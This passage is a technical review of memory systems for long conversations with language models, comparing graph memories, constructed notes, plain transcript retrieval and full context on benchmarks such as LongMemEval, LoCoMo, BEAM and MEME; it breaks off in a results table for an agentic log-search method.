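In the graphs that worked best for Hu and colleagues, the nodes are entities, such as people, objects, events and dates. The system finds the nodes most similar to the question, then adds their neighbours (one-hop expansion). It ranks the sessions that all these nodes came from and gives the top five to the reader model.

Ranking is difficult because one node can lead to many sessions. In the earlier podcast example, the best match might be the node for Rachel, the user's manager. If she comes up in 12 sessions, all 12 get the same score. Hu and colleagues break such ties by counting how many of the collected nodes lead to each session. If the expansion has added a node for the podcast, the session that mentions both Rachel and the podcast moves ahead of the other 11.

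They tested three rankings on LongMemEval, measuring the share of the gold sessions among the first five results:

| Sessions ranked by | No expansion | One-hop expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the session to the question | 95.5% | 86.2% |
| Similarity of the node to the question | 96.4% | 95.9% |
| Similarity of the node, with ties broken by the count | 96.4% | 96.4% |

Following links never improved the top five results, and with the simplest ranking it lowered the score by nine points. The final graph configuration leaves this step out.

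More text in the nodes did help. When the search matched only entity names, it found 91.2% of the gold sessions in LongMemEval-S and 66.1% in the much longer M version. Matching a written description of each entity instead raised these figures to 93.3% and 76.6%. In one example, the user asks what they recently cooked for a friend. Names such as "recipe ideas" didn't lead to the answer, but the description of the node "last weekend" mentions a chocolate cake for a friend's birthday party. A graph that linked similar notes did worse than a flat index, because the links brought in too many irrelevant items.

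### Better evidence, uneven answers

For the full comparison, the flat index held one note per session, containing a summary, facts and keywords. The reader received either the first five sessions or the first 20 keys.

| Benchmark and models | Gold sessions found: flat | Gold sessions found: graph | Accuracy from sessions: flat | Accuracy from sessions: graph | Accuracy from keys: flat | Accuracy from keys: graph |
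|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S, Llama 3.1 8B | 90.5% | 93.6% | 61.4% | 62.0% | 57.0% | 51.8% |
| S, OpenAI models | 92.8% | 96.9% | 76.0% | 89.2% | 75.2% | 69.0% |
| M, Llama 3.1 8B | 70.6% | 76.6% | 52.6% | 54.8% | 47.8% | 42.8% |
| M, OpenAI models | 72.3% | 82.8% | 63.8% | 75.4% | 62.0% | 59.2% |

GPT-4o mini built the memories in the OpenAI rows. The main results name GPT-4o as the reader, but the appendix names GPT-4o mini.

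Graph memory retrieved more evidence than flat memory in all four tests, but answers improved only when the reader received whole sessions. Even then, the gain with Llama on the S version was three questions out of 500. With the OpenAI models the gain was 66 questions, which seems too large for better retrieval to explain. By the earlier formula, to produce that gain, the reader's accuracy on the retrieved text would have to rise from about 0.82 to 0.92, although the reader received five whole sessions in both cases.

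The flat index was also at a disadvantage because it could not use the original text as a key in this comparison. When Hu and colleagues added the text of each session to the flat index, Llama scored 63.8% on S and 56.2% on M, slightly higher than with the graph. With the OpenAI models, the graph still led by 13.6 and 9.4 points.

The retrieval figures also exclude questions about what the assistant said, on which the OpenAI graph did unexpectedly badly. Hu and colleagues built the graph only from the user's messages, so it often lacked the answers. A filter that discards uninformative messages made this worse, especially with the stronger model, which discarded more messages.

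On HaluMem, a benchmark that tests whether systems extract and update memories correctly, the better index depended on the model when the reader received keys. With Llama, the flat index answered 58.6% of questions correctly and the graph 49.4%. With the OpenAI models, the graph answered 63.2% correctly and the flat index 56.5%. The graph also left fewer questions unanswered with these models (16.2% against 27.8%), but it gave more invented answers (20.6% against 15.8%).

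### Two ways to fail with the right evidence

In one of two failures that Hu and colleagues traced in detail, the user asks, "What speed is my new internet plan?" Both indexes returned the session in which the user mentions upgrading to 500 Mbps three weeks earlier, and the graph ranked it first. But the graph's other four sessions were full of dates, from maintenance schedules to shopping logs, and Llama noted the upgrade but then said that the history didn't mention the current plan. With the flat index, whose other sessions covered yoga and meal preparation, Llama answered correctly.

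Hu and colleagues blame the extra time data, but their evidence is one question tested with an 8-billion-parameter reader. They also give an example that favors the graph, in which both indexes found the sessions where the user had kept up a tidying routine for three weeks and later for four, but Llama answered correctly only with the graph's results.

The other failure occurred when the reader received keys. The user asked how the value of a painting of a sunset compared with the price they paid. The graph returned 20 separate entities. One recorded that a flea market find was worth triple its price, another that the find was a piece of art, and others listed the prices of a stand mixer and a vinyl record. Llama replied that it had no information about a painting of a sunset. The flat index returned 20 notes, and Llama answered correctly from the first, which combined the flea market find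 with the user's interest in art history.

According to the storage figures for LongMemEval-S, a note averages about 270 tokens and an entity description about 23, so the reader also received far more text from 20 flat notes (roughly 5,400 tokens) than from 20 graph entities (roughly 460). With the OpenAI models, the graph scored only 6.2 points lower with about a twelfth of the text. A comparison at equal length might have favored the graph, but Hu and colleagues didn't run one. Building the graph took 1,181 minutes, compared with 156 for the flat notes.

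### Finding more evidence without better answers

Sun (2026), in *Entity-Memory Graph Retrieval Improves Evidence Coverage in Long-Conversation Question Answering*, isolated the effect of the graph more strictly. The graph and flat searches both used the original LoCoMo turns, the same embeddings and the same reader, GPT-3.5-turbo, and retrieved the same number of turns. The graph links each turn to the people and things it mentions and to the turns just before and after it. A turn's score is 0.3 times its entity score plus 0.7 times its cosine similarity. A turn next to a match gets half of the match's entity score.

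| Turns retrieved | Evidence found: plain | Evidence found: graph | F1: plain | F1: graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59.4% | 64.2% | 39.9 | 39.8 |
| 10 | 68.9% | 74.5% | 41.8 | 42.1 |
| 25 | 79.7% | 84.5% | 42.1 | 42.6 |
| 50 | 86.7% | 90.3% | 42.1 | 41.8 |

The graph found significantly more evidence at every length, but F1 never changed significantly. One reason is that extra evidence of any kind hardly helped this reader. Going from 5 to 50 turns with plain search raised the evidence found by 27 points and F1 by only 2.2. At that rate, the graph's gain of 4.7 points at 25 turns would add about 0.4 to F1, too little for the test to detect. A stronger reader might make better use of the evidence.

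F1 may also not have reflected some gains. On a question about how long a couple had been married, one version of the search missed the evidence, and the reader gave a wrong but wordy answer that scored 0.429. A fuller version found the evidence, and the reader's correct answer, "5 years", scored only 0.364.

### When the graph replaces the text

Rusu, Khanzadeh and Alalfi (2026), in *Selective Forgetting*, replaced the original turns with a graph. GPT-4o mini converted each LongMemEval turn into nodes such as people, events and preferences. For each question, the system took the five best nodes and followed links for up to two steps, stopping at 15 nodes. The flat baseline gave the same reader the five turns most similar to the question, in their original words.

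| Type | Questions | Flat, correct | Graph, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single session, user | 70 | 65 | 54 |
| Single session, assistant | 56 | 51 | 34 |
| Single session, preference | 30 | 11 | 7 |
| Knowledge update | 78 | 46 | 40 |
| Multi-session | 133 | 58 | 53 |
| Temporal | 133 | 37 | 39 |
| All | 500 | 268 | 227 |

The graph did better than flat memory only on temporal questions, and its gain of two questions out of 133 is well within chance. Its largest loss was on questions about what the assistant had said. Unlike Hu and colleagues, Rusu and colleagues did extract facts from the assistant's messages, so leaving those messages out can't be the only cause of such losses. They suggest that breaking a reply into entities loses which item the assistant recommended. On update questions, the system sometimes kept an old value it should have replaced. Rusu and colleagues limit their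 conclusions to this pipeline, which used a single small extraction model.

Accuracy fell further, to 30.0%, when all 500 histories were merged into one graph of 27,021 nodes. Deleting the least important 9.8% of the nodes changed accuracy to 28.4%, which isn't a significant difference.

### An explicit graph against a cheaper index

Graphs can also compete with plain search on the same data and still be hard to justify on cost. In *MemCode*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) rewrote the LoCoMo dialogues as 5,911 short facts, each with a pointer to the original turns. They then ran HippoRAG 2 on the same facts, which builds a graph of entities and relations and spreads scores outward from the nodes that match the question, so a node that many paths reach ranks higher.

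| Search over the same facts | Correct out of 1,540 |
|---|---|
| Embeddings, 40 facts | 1,149 |
| Embeddings and BM25, 20 facts each | 1,182 |
| HippoRAG 2, 40 facts | 1,200 |
| MemCode, 40 facts | 1,203 |

The three-question gap between HippoRAG 2 and MemCode is within MemCode's run-to-run variation, since its scores ranged from 1,199 to 1,212 over six runs. HippoRAG 2 made 12,779 more model calls than MemCode and took 34 minutes to build its graph. Each search took 2.86 seconds, 47.8 times as long as with MemCode.

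MemCode adds some of the function of a graph to a flat memory, without using entities or named relations. It assigns each fact a set of codes from a fixed list of 1,024 and records which codes tend to occur together. Half of its results come from embedding search and half from facts whose codes often occur with those of the question. HippoRAG 2 answered 51 more questions correctly than embedding search alone, so its graph links seem useful. Adding BM25 to embedding search takes much less compute and closed 33 questions of that 51-question gap.

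### Where graphs gain the most

Sentence graphs take little computation to build because the links don't require a language model. *SGMem* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) splits the sessions into sentences with a standard tool and links each sentence to its session and to its most similar sentences. A search finds up to 15 matching sentences, follows one link from each, and ranks each session by the average similarity of its sentences to the question.

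Both methods retrieved ten sessions and ten extracted facts, with Qwen2.5-32B as the reader. On LongMemEval, accuracy was 68.4% with plain retrieval and 73.0% with the sentence graph, a gain of 23 questions. On a sample of 500 LoCoMo questions, the graph raised accuracy from 50.2% to 54.2%, but full context reached 55.8%. Some of the gain probably comes from matching single sentences, which a flat index could also do. Following more links lowered accuracy on LoCoMo and helped only slightly on LongMemEval.

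Mnemis, the system that Tang and colleagues compared with plain retrieval on LongMemEval, uses its graph differently. A model groups entities into categories, then groups those into broader ones, and an entity can belong to several. At question time, a model starts with the broadest categories and chooses which branches to follow. For example, one LoCoMo question is which cities Dave visited in 2023. One of the answers, Detroit, is in a long message that mentions a conference there. A similarity search can easily miss that message, but the model can reach it by going from "Geography" to "Geographical Locations" to "Detroit". Mnemis also runs an ordinary search, then reranks the results of both.

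On LoCoMo's multi-hop questions with GPT-4o mini, Mnemis scored 89.7%, plain retrieval 59.9% and full context 66.8%. On LongMemEval's multi-session questions, the scores were 76.7%, 47.4% and 38.3%. These are the largest gains for a graph in these comparisons, and they come on the questions graphs should help with. But with Mnemis, the reader received up to 20 entities and 20 relations on top of the ten pieces of dialogue it got from plain retrieval, so the gains can't be attributed to the links alone. Mnemis's best overall LoCoMo score, 93.9% with GPT-4.1-mini, is also slightly above Penfield Labs' estimated maximum, as ContextFact's was.

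Acuña (2026), in *EngramaBench*, tested questions that join separate areas of a user's life, such as work and family. The benchmark has five invented people, each with 20 conversations and 30 questions. GPT-4o answered from the full history, from Mem0 and from Engrama, Acuña's own graph memory:

| Questions | Number | Full context | Engrama | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One area of life | 30 | 0.734 | 0.600 | 0.285 |
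| Several areas | 30 | 0.629 | 0.653 | 0.527 |
| Several areas, with dates | 30 | 0.390 | 0.323 | 0.236 |
| Made-up premises | 40 | 0.975 | 0.800 | 1.000 |
| Drawing a wider conclusion | 20 | 0.331 | 0.296 | 0.226 |
| Weighted total | 150 | 0.619 | 0.537 | 0.481 |

Engrama leads by 0.024 on questions across several areas, which is less than one correct answer out of 30. It loses by about seven questions on made-up premises. Acuña attributes this loss to the links, which can lead to plausible but irrelevant evidence for something that never happened, much like the similar sessions in UtilMem. Answering all 150 questions cost $0.67 with Engrama and $3.33 with full context, although the first figure leaves out the cost of building the graph.

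The small lead also depends on a layer, unrelated to links, that turns the retrieved evidence into a specific form of answer, such as a date or a name. Without this layer, Engrama's score on questions across several areas fell to 0.603, below the full-context score.

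## Memory Tax: memory systems against plain search of the transcript

A memory system can do worse than full context because it gives the model only part of the history or because it rewrites that part. Plain retrieval selects passages from the transcript without rewriting them, so any gap between it and full context comes from the selection. A gap between plain retrieval and a memory system comes mostly from rewriting, although memory systems often search differently too.

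*Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian et al., 2026) compared all three on the same questions. It tested 11 memory systems, including A-Mem, LightMem, MemoryOS, SimpleMem, three graph memories, and two systems that learned their memory operations through reinforcement learning. Its plain retrieval splits the transcript into chunks of about 1,000 characters, searches them with BM25 and embeddings, and reranks the results. In a two-round version, the reader model checks whether the first chunks are enough and, if not, writes a second query.

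The benchmarks are LongMemEval-S, a multiple-choice form of PersonaMem v2, and MINT-Eval. The histories in MINT-Eval contain many similar items that keep changing, such as commits to a code project. The last two columns below give the average and best accuracy of the 11 memory systems.

| Benchmark | Reader | Full context | Plain retrieval, one round | Plain retrieval, two rounds | Memory, average | Memory, best |
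|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongMemEval-S | Qwen3.5-4B | 58.6% | 70.2% | 72.2% | 61.9% | 71.0% |
| LongMemEval-S | Qwen3.6-27B | 68.4% | 77.6% | 81.4% | 73.7% | 79.4% |
| LongMemEval-S | GPT-5.6 Luna | 84.0% | 82.0% | 90.0% | 77.3% | 84.0% |
| PersonaMem v2 | Qwen3.5-4B | 30.1% | 37.2% | 36.2% | 34.8% | 38.2% |
| PersonaMem v2 | Qwen3.6-27B | 45.4% | 46.8% | 48.7% | 45.6% | 50.2% |
| PersonaMem v2 | GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.6% | 45.1% | 48.4% | 42.4% | 45.9% |
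| MINT-Eval | Qwen3.5-4B | 26.9% | 25.8% | 26.1% | 20.8% | 27.0% |
| MINT-Eval | Qwen3.6-27B | 28.7% | 28.6% | 33.1% | 24.3% | 33.3% |
| MINT-Eval | GPT-5.6 Luna | 39.7% | 29.9% | 34.5% | 29.0% | 38.4% |

Across eleven memory systems, three benchmarks and three readers, 90 of the 99 results are below two-round retrieval. The other nine are higher by at most 3.9 points, and none of them is on LongMemEval. Two-round retrieval benefits from an extra model call that many of the memory systems don't make. Compared with one-round retrieval, 75 results are lower, 22 are higher and two are equal.

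On LongMemEval, rewriting explains most of the loss. With the two Qwen readers, plain retrieval beat full context by 9 to 12 points, and the average memory system kept only part of that gain. With GPT-5.6 Luna, one-round retrieval and full context differed by two questions on a 100-question subset, but no memory system beat the full transcript. On MINT-Eval, however, full context with GPT-5.6 Luna beat even two-round retrieval by 5.2 points, so selecting text reduced accuracy before any rewriting.

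The comparison is somewhat unfair to systems with small stores, because He and colleagues matched the share of the store that each system retrieved, not the amount of text. With GPT-5.6 Luna on LongMemEval, plain retrieval returned 1.91% of a 122,500-token store, or about 2,300 tokens, while LightMem returned 3.48% of a 9,670-token store, or about 340 tokens. Some of LightMem's loss may come from giving the reader model so little text.

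### Counting gains and losses question by question

He and colleagues call the questions that only plain retrieval answers correctly the memory tax, and the questions that only the memory system answers correctly the memory benefit. Both are shares of all questions, measured against one-round retrieval, so

memory accuracy = plain retrieval accuracy + benefit − tax

SimpleMem scored 73.6% on LongMemEval with Qwen3.6-27B, against 77.6% for plain retrieval. Of the 500 questions, it missed 60 that plain retrieval answered correctly, a memory tax of 12.0 points. The 4.0-point gap in scores implies that it also answered 40 correctly that plain retrieval missed, a benefit of 8.0 points.

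Some of this comes from guessing rather than the memory system. PersonaMem's questions have four options, so if two methods guess independently, there is a 1/4 × 3/4 = 19% chance that only the first is right, and the same chance that only the second is. Guessing therefore makes the tax and the benefit look larger by the same amount, which leaves the net result unchanged.

Memory-R2 splits conversations into one-line facts, which can make its answers better or worse than those from plain retrieval. When asked how many properties the user had viewed before making an offer on a townhouse, it correctly answered four, because every viewing was a short fact and they all fit in the prompt. Plain retrieval returned longer chunks, missed some viewings and answered one. The user had also said that 500 points at a shop called FreshMart earn a $5 discount, but Memory-R2's note mentions a "500 points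 discount offer" without the amount, and the reader answered $1. Plain retrieval found the original sentence and answered $5.

Searching the transcript alongside the notes recovers many such losses. When He and colleagues added this to SimpleMem, its accuracy on LongMemEval rose from 73.6% to 82.8%, and its tax fell from 12.0 to 5.2 points. It then answered seven more questions correctly than two-round plain retrieval. On PersonaMem, the same change raised MemoryOS from 48.2% to 53.0%, 4.3 points above two-round retrieval. Notes can therefore improve results when used with the transcript, even if they are a poor replacement for it.

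### Eight retrievers and eight context budgets

The October 2026 study by Zhou and colleagues controls the amount of text more strictly. They ran six memory systems and plain retrieval on LongMemEval-S and on BEAM-100K, a benchmark with 20 long conversations. Qwen3-30B wrote the memories and answered the questions. In the first test, each system kept its own search method and number of results:

| Method | LongMemEval-S | BEAM-100K | Building one LongMemEval store |
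|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval, all turns, Qwen3 embeddings | 78.0% | 56.0% | no model calls |
| Plain retrieval, all turns, MiniLM embeddings | 63.2% | 56.2% | no model calls |
| LightMem | 64.0% | 51.5% | 6 minutes |
| HyperMem | 61.8% | 40.1% | 88 minutes |
| Mem0 | 57.0% | 42.7% | 42 minutes |
| MemoryBank | 56.2% | 53.9% | 8 minutes |
| A-Mem | 47.4% | 33.5% | 215 minutes |
| SimpleMem | 46.4% | 29.0% | 24 minutes |
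| Full context, latest 100,000 tokens | 22.2% | 24.4% | no model calls |

No memory system beat the best plain retrieval on either benchmark. The embedding model matters as much here as it did in Wang's test. LightMem narrowly beats plain retrieval that uses MiniLM embeddings but loses by 14 points to plain retrieval that uses Qwen3 embeddings. Part of that loss probably comes from LightMem's default setting, which builds its store from the user's turns only. When He and colleagues added the assistant's turns, its LongMemEval accuracy rose from 70.6% to 78.8% with their reader.

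The 22.2% for full context is too low to be typical. The 100,000-token cap removed only about the oldest eighth of each history. In the scores published with MemPro, Qwen3-30B answered 122 of the 156 single-session questions correctly from full transcripts, which would give it 24% on all 500 questions even if it had missed every other one. Qwen3.5-4B, a much smaller model, scored 58.6% with full context in He and colleagues' test. Something in the prompt or the setup probably lowered the score here, so this test is weak evidence about full context in general. It is still a good comparison of memory systems with plain retrieval, since both gave the model short prompts.

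In the main experiment, Zhou and colleagues kept each finished store fixed and searched it with eight retrievers: BM25, a learned word-matching model, three embedding models, and three combinations of BM25 with embeddings. They also tried eight limits on the retrieved text, four by number of items (3 to 20) and four by tokens (200 to 2,000). Plain retrieval was the strongest overall across these 64 combinations. Some memory systems were competitive at a fixed number of items, but these gains often shrank when every method received a similar number of tokens.

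Memory did help in two situations. One is a very tight token budget. On LongMemEval, memory systems beat plain search at 200 tokens with every reader. A few short facts fit into 200 tokens, while a single long reply may not. With the smallest reader, Qwen3-1.7B, memory systems led at all four token limits. This agrees with Peng's finding that Mem0 stores beat full context only with GPT-4o mini, the weakest of the three readers Peng tested.

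The other is abstention, which is tested with questions the history doesn't answer. With a 1,000-token limit, the best memory system on these questions scored 76.7% on LongMemEval, against 70.0% for the best plain retrieval, and 76.2% against 61.2% on BEAM. The leads amount to two questions out of 30 and the equivalent of six out of 40. SimpleMem led on LongMemEval and HyperMem on BEAM. Both did poorly overall in their original configurations, so they may have gained here by declining to answer more often, as systems can on LoCoMo's adversarial questions.

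Plain retrieval was better on most other question types, including those that memory construction should help with. It led by 9.7 points on knowledge updates in LongMemEval, and on multi-session questions it led by 5.0 points in LongMemEval and 10.1 in BEAM. Zhou and colleagues compared the best of six memory systems with the best of three plain baselines for each type, which slightly favors memory.

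### Losses in writing and losses in search

Rewriting a transcript can lose information or store it in a form that is hard to search. Zhou and colleagues' oracle test on BEAM distinguishes these two problems. With perfect search, MemoryBank and A-Mem scored close to plain retrieval with perfect search, so they had kept most of what the questions needed. With their best real searches, they scored 21 to 22 points lower. Mem0, LightMem, SimpleMem and HyperMem stayed well below plain retrieval even with perfect search, which suggests they lost information during construction. Plain retrieval also fell far short of its own oracle score, so it would benefit from better search too.

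He and colleagues measured construction losses by having human annotators trace 500 sampled turns to the notes made from them. MemoryOS kept 98.4% of the turns intact, while Memory-R2 kept 72.6%. Memory-R2's other turns lost some or most of their content or had no note at all. Some errors are small changes of meaning. For example, when a user said that a laptop backpack had arrived on 20 January, SimpleMem recorded that date as the day the user started using it.

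Although MemoryOS lost almost no information, it scored 4.2 points below one-round retrieval on LongMemEval with Qwen3.6-27B. He and colleagues found that stored evidence often ranked lower than the original turn would have, because the system had split it across several notes, mixed it with unrelated details, or reworded it so that it matched the question less well.

*Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits accuracy in a similar way. Its baseline, RAW-RAG, cuts the transcript into 256-token windows, finds the 128 most similar to the question and keeps 15 after reranking. RAW-RAG scored highest among the memory systems in six of seven tests. The margins were often tiny (0.13 points on LongMemEval), and not every system ran under the same conditions. The Mem0 row, for example, repeats scores from Mem0's own paper, including the apparently mislabelled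 columns.

The more useful results concern coverage, the share of questions for which a system retrieves enough evidence, and utilization, the reader's accuracy on those questions:

| System | MemoryAgentBench coverage | MemoryAgentBench utilization | MEME coverage | MEME utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAW-RAG | 45.3% | 84.4% | 76.4% | 73.8% |
| Mem0 | 40.0% | 82.4% | 63.2% | 65.5% |
| EMem | 34.7% | 89.7% | 50.1% | 86.6% |
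| MemMachine | 21.5% | 84.3% | 70.4% | 82.7% |
| MemU | 19.1% | 89.4% | 35.7% | 84.2% |

Coverage corresponds to *s* × *r* in the earlier formula and utilization to *u*. Systems differ much more in coverage than in utilization, and RAW-RAG has the highest coverage on both benchmarks. Its utilization is not the highest, partly because each system's figure covers a different set of questions, and a system that finds less evidence may find it mainly for easier ones. On MEME, a benchmark about facts that change and depend on one another, coverage times utilization is slightly higher for MemMachine (58%), which also keeps the original messages, than for RAW-RAG (56%).

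To test whether better search could make up for rewriting the transcript, Bao and colleagues used the gold evidence to pick the best items from each system's complete store. On MEME with GPT-4o mini, RAW-RAG and MemMachine then scored about 57.5%, compared with 61.6% when the model was given the original evidence. The systems that had replaced the transcript with notes still scored much lower.

Mem0's updating step, which is supposed to keep facts current, did little. Bao and colleagues examined 33,902 of its decisions on LoCoMo and found that only 1.9% changed or deleted any stored text. When they turned off updates and deletions, so that Mem0 could only add facts, its accuracy rose from 67.4% to 69.4%.

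Selecting only part of the history lowers accuracy on MEME questions in which a change to one fact forces a change in another. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 82% of these correctly from the gold evidence and 48% from the full history, but 4% with RAW-RAG and at most 9% with any memory system. As with other updated facts, a search can find the old value and miss the text that makes it out of date, which in these questions is a rule. Across all of MEME, full context scored 20 points higher than RAW-RAG with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but 10 points lower with GPT-4o mini.

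*WhenLoss* (Yu, Lin and Wu, 2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion about raw text. It measures writing loss as the drop in score when a reader is given a system's entire store instead of the gold evidence, and search loss as the further drop when the reader is given only the retrieved items. An answer counts as correct if it contains the reference answer word for word. On LongMemEval, three readers given the gold evidence scored 0.53 on average.

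| What the system stores | Entire store | Retrieved items | Writing loss | Search loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chunks | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Summaries | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Evidence for predicted questions (EPC) | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

The original chunks lose the most because Yu and colleagues limited every store to 5,000 tokens, about 4% of the history, and deleted the oldest chunks when it was full. Plain retrieval normally has no such limit. They also cut the "full context" condition to the latest 32,000 tokens, so its score of 0.18 doesn't measure performance with the whole transcript.

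The results do apply when the store has to be small. EPC, the paper's own method, has a model guess five questions someone might later ask about a session and keeps the evidence for them. It beat ordinary summaries by 0.11 with a 2,000-token store and by 0.01 with a 20,000-token one. On LoCoMo, where the transcript fits without being cut, notes retrieved from a 2,000-token EPC store scored 0.46, the same as the full transcript.

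### The case for constructed memory

Developers of memory systems disagree about how much to rewrite the transcript. *From Retrieval to Reconstruction* (2026), which proposes a constructed memory for dialogue, argues that ranking passages does not by itself combine facts, and that a memory should distinguish what someone claimed from what happened. *Reproducing LightMem* (2026) points out that plain retrieval depends more heavily on the search. *Storage Is Not Memory* (Adler and Zehavi, 2026), which presents a memory system called True Memory, criticizes rewriting and calls extraction before the question arrives "the wrong primitive".

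A better argument for constructing memories is that most benchmarks only ask for facts, which plain search is good at finding. He and colleagues tested a crude search that picked the two rarest words in each question and took random chunks containing them. It scored 58.8% on LoCoMo and 46.2% on LongMemEval. Questions that depend on unstated preferences leave more room for improvement. On PersonaMem v2, a Stanford memory system called MEMORILLA scored 44.6% with short written answers, against 30.9% for the best competing method and 27.9% for full context, according to its developers. In one case, it connected a request to an earlier mention of iron deficiency that shared no words with it.

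Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built tests for this kind of use in *RAG in a Trenchcoat*. They first showed that a simple system, BRIDGE, performs about as well as much more complex ones on factual recall. BRIDGE writes a note for each block of conversation, keeps the original text, and gives the reader model three blocks in full and seven as notes. It scored 1.4 points below the best published system on LongMemEval, which is within the margin of error. Without the three full blocks, its accuracy on questions about what the assistant had said fell by 30 points.

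In the new tests, the final request never mentions the memory it depends on. In one history, the user remarks during a review of an incident that every public endpoint (an address where a program accepts requests) must have rate limiting. Later the user asks for a password-reset endpoint, and the answer passes only if it includes rate limiting. Other tests involve a convention or procedure that the user follows several times without stating it. Each test has 20 scenarios, and a model grades the answers:

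| Test | Mem0 | LangMem | Graphiti | BRIDGE | Strong model with full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apply a stated rule | 40% | 80% | 70% | 35% | 90% |
| Avoid a banned approach | 75% | 90% | 65% | 55% | 95% |
| Keep to a rule over five turns | 55% | 75% | 70% | 40% | 95% |
| Follow an unstated coding style | 46% | 47% | 76% | 81% | 95% |
| Follow an unstated procedure | 50% | 55% | 49% | 88% | 84% |

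LangMem, which extracts separate facts, did best with rules because it stores each rule as its own item. It did badly with patterns the user never stated, since it had nothing to extract. BRIDGE's notes describe a whole block of work, which preserves the pattern but leaves a rule as one phrase among many. Liu and colleagues don't interpret gaps below about 15 points, but the largest gaps here are 33 to 45 points.

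These tests don't include plain retrieval, so they can't show that constructed memory beats it, but they do show that finding the evidence isn't enough. BRIDGE's search returned the block with the rule in all 20 scenarios of the first test, and in 12 of its 13 failures the reader had the rule in the user's original words. When Liu and colleagues added a step that copies standing instructions from the retrieved notes to the top of the prompt, the pass rate rose from 53% to 95%. A general summary in the same place lowered it to 40%.

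LangMem's advantage also depends on how many similar rules there are. In a harder version with more sessions, some on subjects close to the rule, its pass rate fell from 83% to 43%, about the same as BRIDGE's 44%. The last column of the table comes from a stronger model than the memory systems used, so it isn't a fair comparison of methods. Still, it is the only column without a weak result, and the histories for the rule tests are only ten sessions long, short enough to put in the prompt every time.

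## BEAM and log search: conversations too long for the context window

A strong model can avoid the losses from search and rewriting by reading the whole transcript, but only while the transcript fits in its context window. *Beyond a Million Tokens* (Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues, 2025) introduces the BEAM benchmark to test conversations that exceed this limit. It has 100 conversations between a user and an assistant, with lengths of about 128,000 tokens (usually labelled 100K), 500,000, 1 million and 10 million. At the longest length, the user sends 10,435 messages on average.

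Language models wrote each BEAM conversation from a plan for one invented user, e.g. someone who is building a search system or organizing a wedding. The parts of the conversation that don't contain the answer still concern the same person and often the same project, unlike the borrowed filler in LongMemEval. So a search for the number of tasks in one work sprint also finds task counts for other sprints.

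Each conversation has 20 questions, two of each type. Seven types are familiar from other benchmarks: single facts, evidence from several places, updated facts, dates, preferences, summaries, and questions the conversation doesn't answer. BEAM adds three more:

- **Instruction following** checks whether the answer obeys a standing request from earlier in the conversation.
- **Event ordering** requires a list of events in the right order.
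- **Contradiction resolution** concerns two statements that can't both be true, and a full answer has to point out the conflict.

Annotators split each reference answer into small requirements, and an LLM judge gives 0, 0.5 or 1 for each. A score of 0.3 therefore doesn't mean that 30% of the answers were right. Event ordering uses Kendall's tau. Without ties, this is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. If the correct order is A, B, C, D and the answer gives A, C, B, D, five of the six pairs are right, so the score is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67.

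### Full context and retrieval at four lengths

Tavakoli and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-32B, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 nano. Each model answered once from the transcript and once from the five pairs of messages most similar to the question. The scores below are averages over the four models. The last two columns leave out the questions that the conversation doesn't answer.

| Length | Full context | Retrieval | Full context, answerable only | Retrieval, answerable only |
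|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128,000 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| 500,000 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 1 million | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| 10 million | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

At the shortest length, most of retrieval's lead comes from the unanswerable questions, probably because it is easier to notice that something is missing from five pairs of messages than from a long transcript. On the answerable questions, Qwen did better with full context at that length (0.28 against 0.23), and Llama 4 Maverick did about equally well with either method up to 1 million tokens. Full context lost its usual advantage on questions about updated facts, and at 1 million tokens all four models scored at least twice as high on them with retrieval.

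None of the four models can take in 10 million tokens, so Tavakoli and colleagues gave each one the latest part of the conversation that fit. For a model with a 1-million-token window, that is the last tenth. The models scored 0.05 to 0.10 on single facts with the shortened transcript and 0.28 to 0.38 with retrieval. Qwen's window holds only 128,000 tokens, so it must already have lost most of the transcript at 500,000 tokens, where its score on single facts fell from 0.43 to 0.17.

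Retrieval also got worse at 10 million tokens, because the five pairs had to be chosen from about ten times as many candidates. Returning 15 pairs instead of 5 raised scores by 6% to 11%, depending on conversation length, and returning 20 lowered them slightly. All four models are old, and a current model would probably score much higher with either method, but a 1-million-token window still can't hold the longest conversations.

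### A model that searches for itself

Ordinary retrieval runs one search, usually with the user's question as the query, and the reader model must answer from the results. Another approach keeps the transcript as an unedited log and gives the model a search tool. The model writes a query, reads the results, and can then search again with other words, a date range or a name from the results. A model that uses tools in a loop like this is called an agent.

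*When Your Agent Opens the Chat App* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) describes an agent of this kind called ReFind. It searches the log with BM25, so building the index takes no model calls. Each search returns the five best exchanges, each with the two before it and the two after it. The search favors sessions with several matches and skips sessions it has already returned. The model saves useful results as notes, and after at most four rounds a separate call answers from the notes.

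One LongMemEval question, dated 11 March 2023, is whether the user went to a museum with a friend two months earlier. ReFind dealt with it as follows:

1. The model searched for "museum", "friend", "two months ago" and similar phrases. The results included a trip to the Science Museum with a friend in October 2022, a trip to the Natural History Museum with the user's father in February 2023, and a lecture at the History Museum in January 2023.
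2. It saved seven results, including some that turned out to be irrelevant.
3. It worked out that "two months ago" meant January and searched that month, while the tool left out the sessions it had already returned.
4. It saved one more January result.
5. The final call compared the eight notes and answered no, because the January visit didn't involve a friend.

The October visit matches both "museum" and "friend", so a reader given only that result might well have answered yes. Here the model could check the candidates against the date and look for others. The method avoids some retrieval noise because the model can follow a poor search with a better one and leave unhelpful results out of the final prompt. Some noise remains, since the October visit was still among the notes and the model had to recognize that it was the wrong one.

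Li and colleagues tested ReFind with GPT-5-mini on 50 questions from LongMemEval-S and 15 from the longer M version:

| Method | S | M |
|---|---|---|
| Long prompt | 82.0% | 53.3% |
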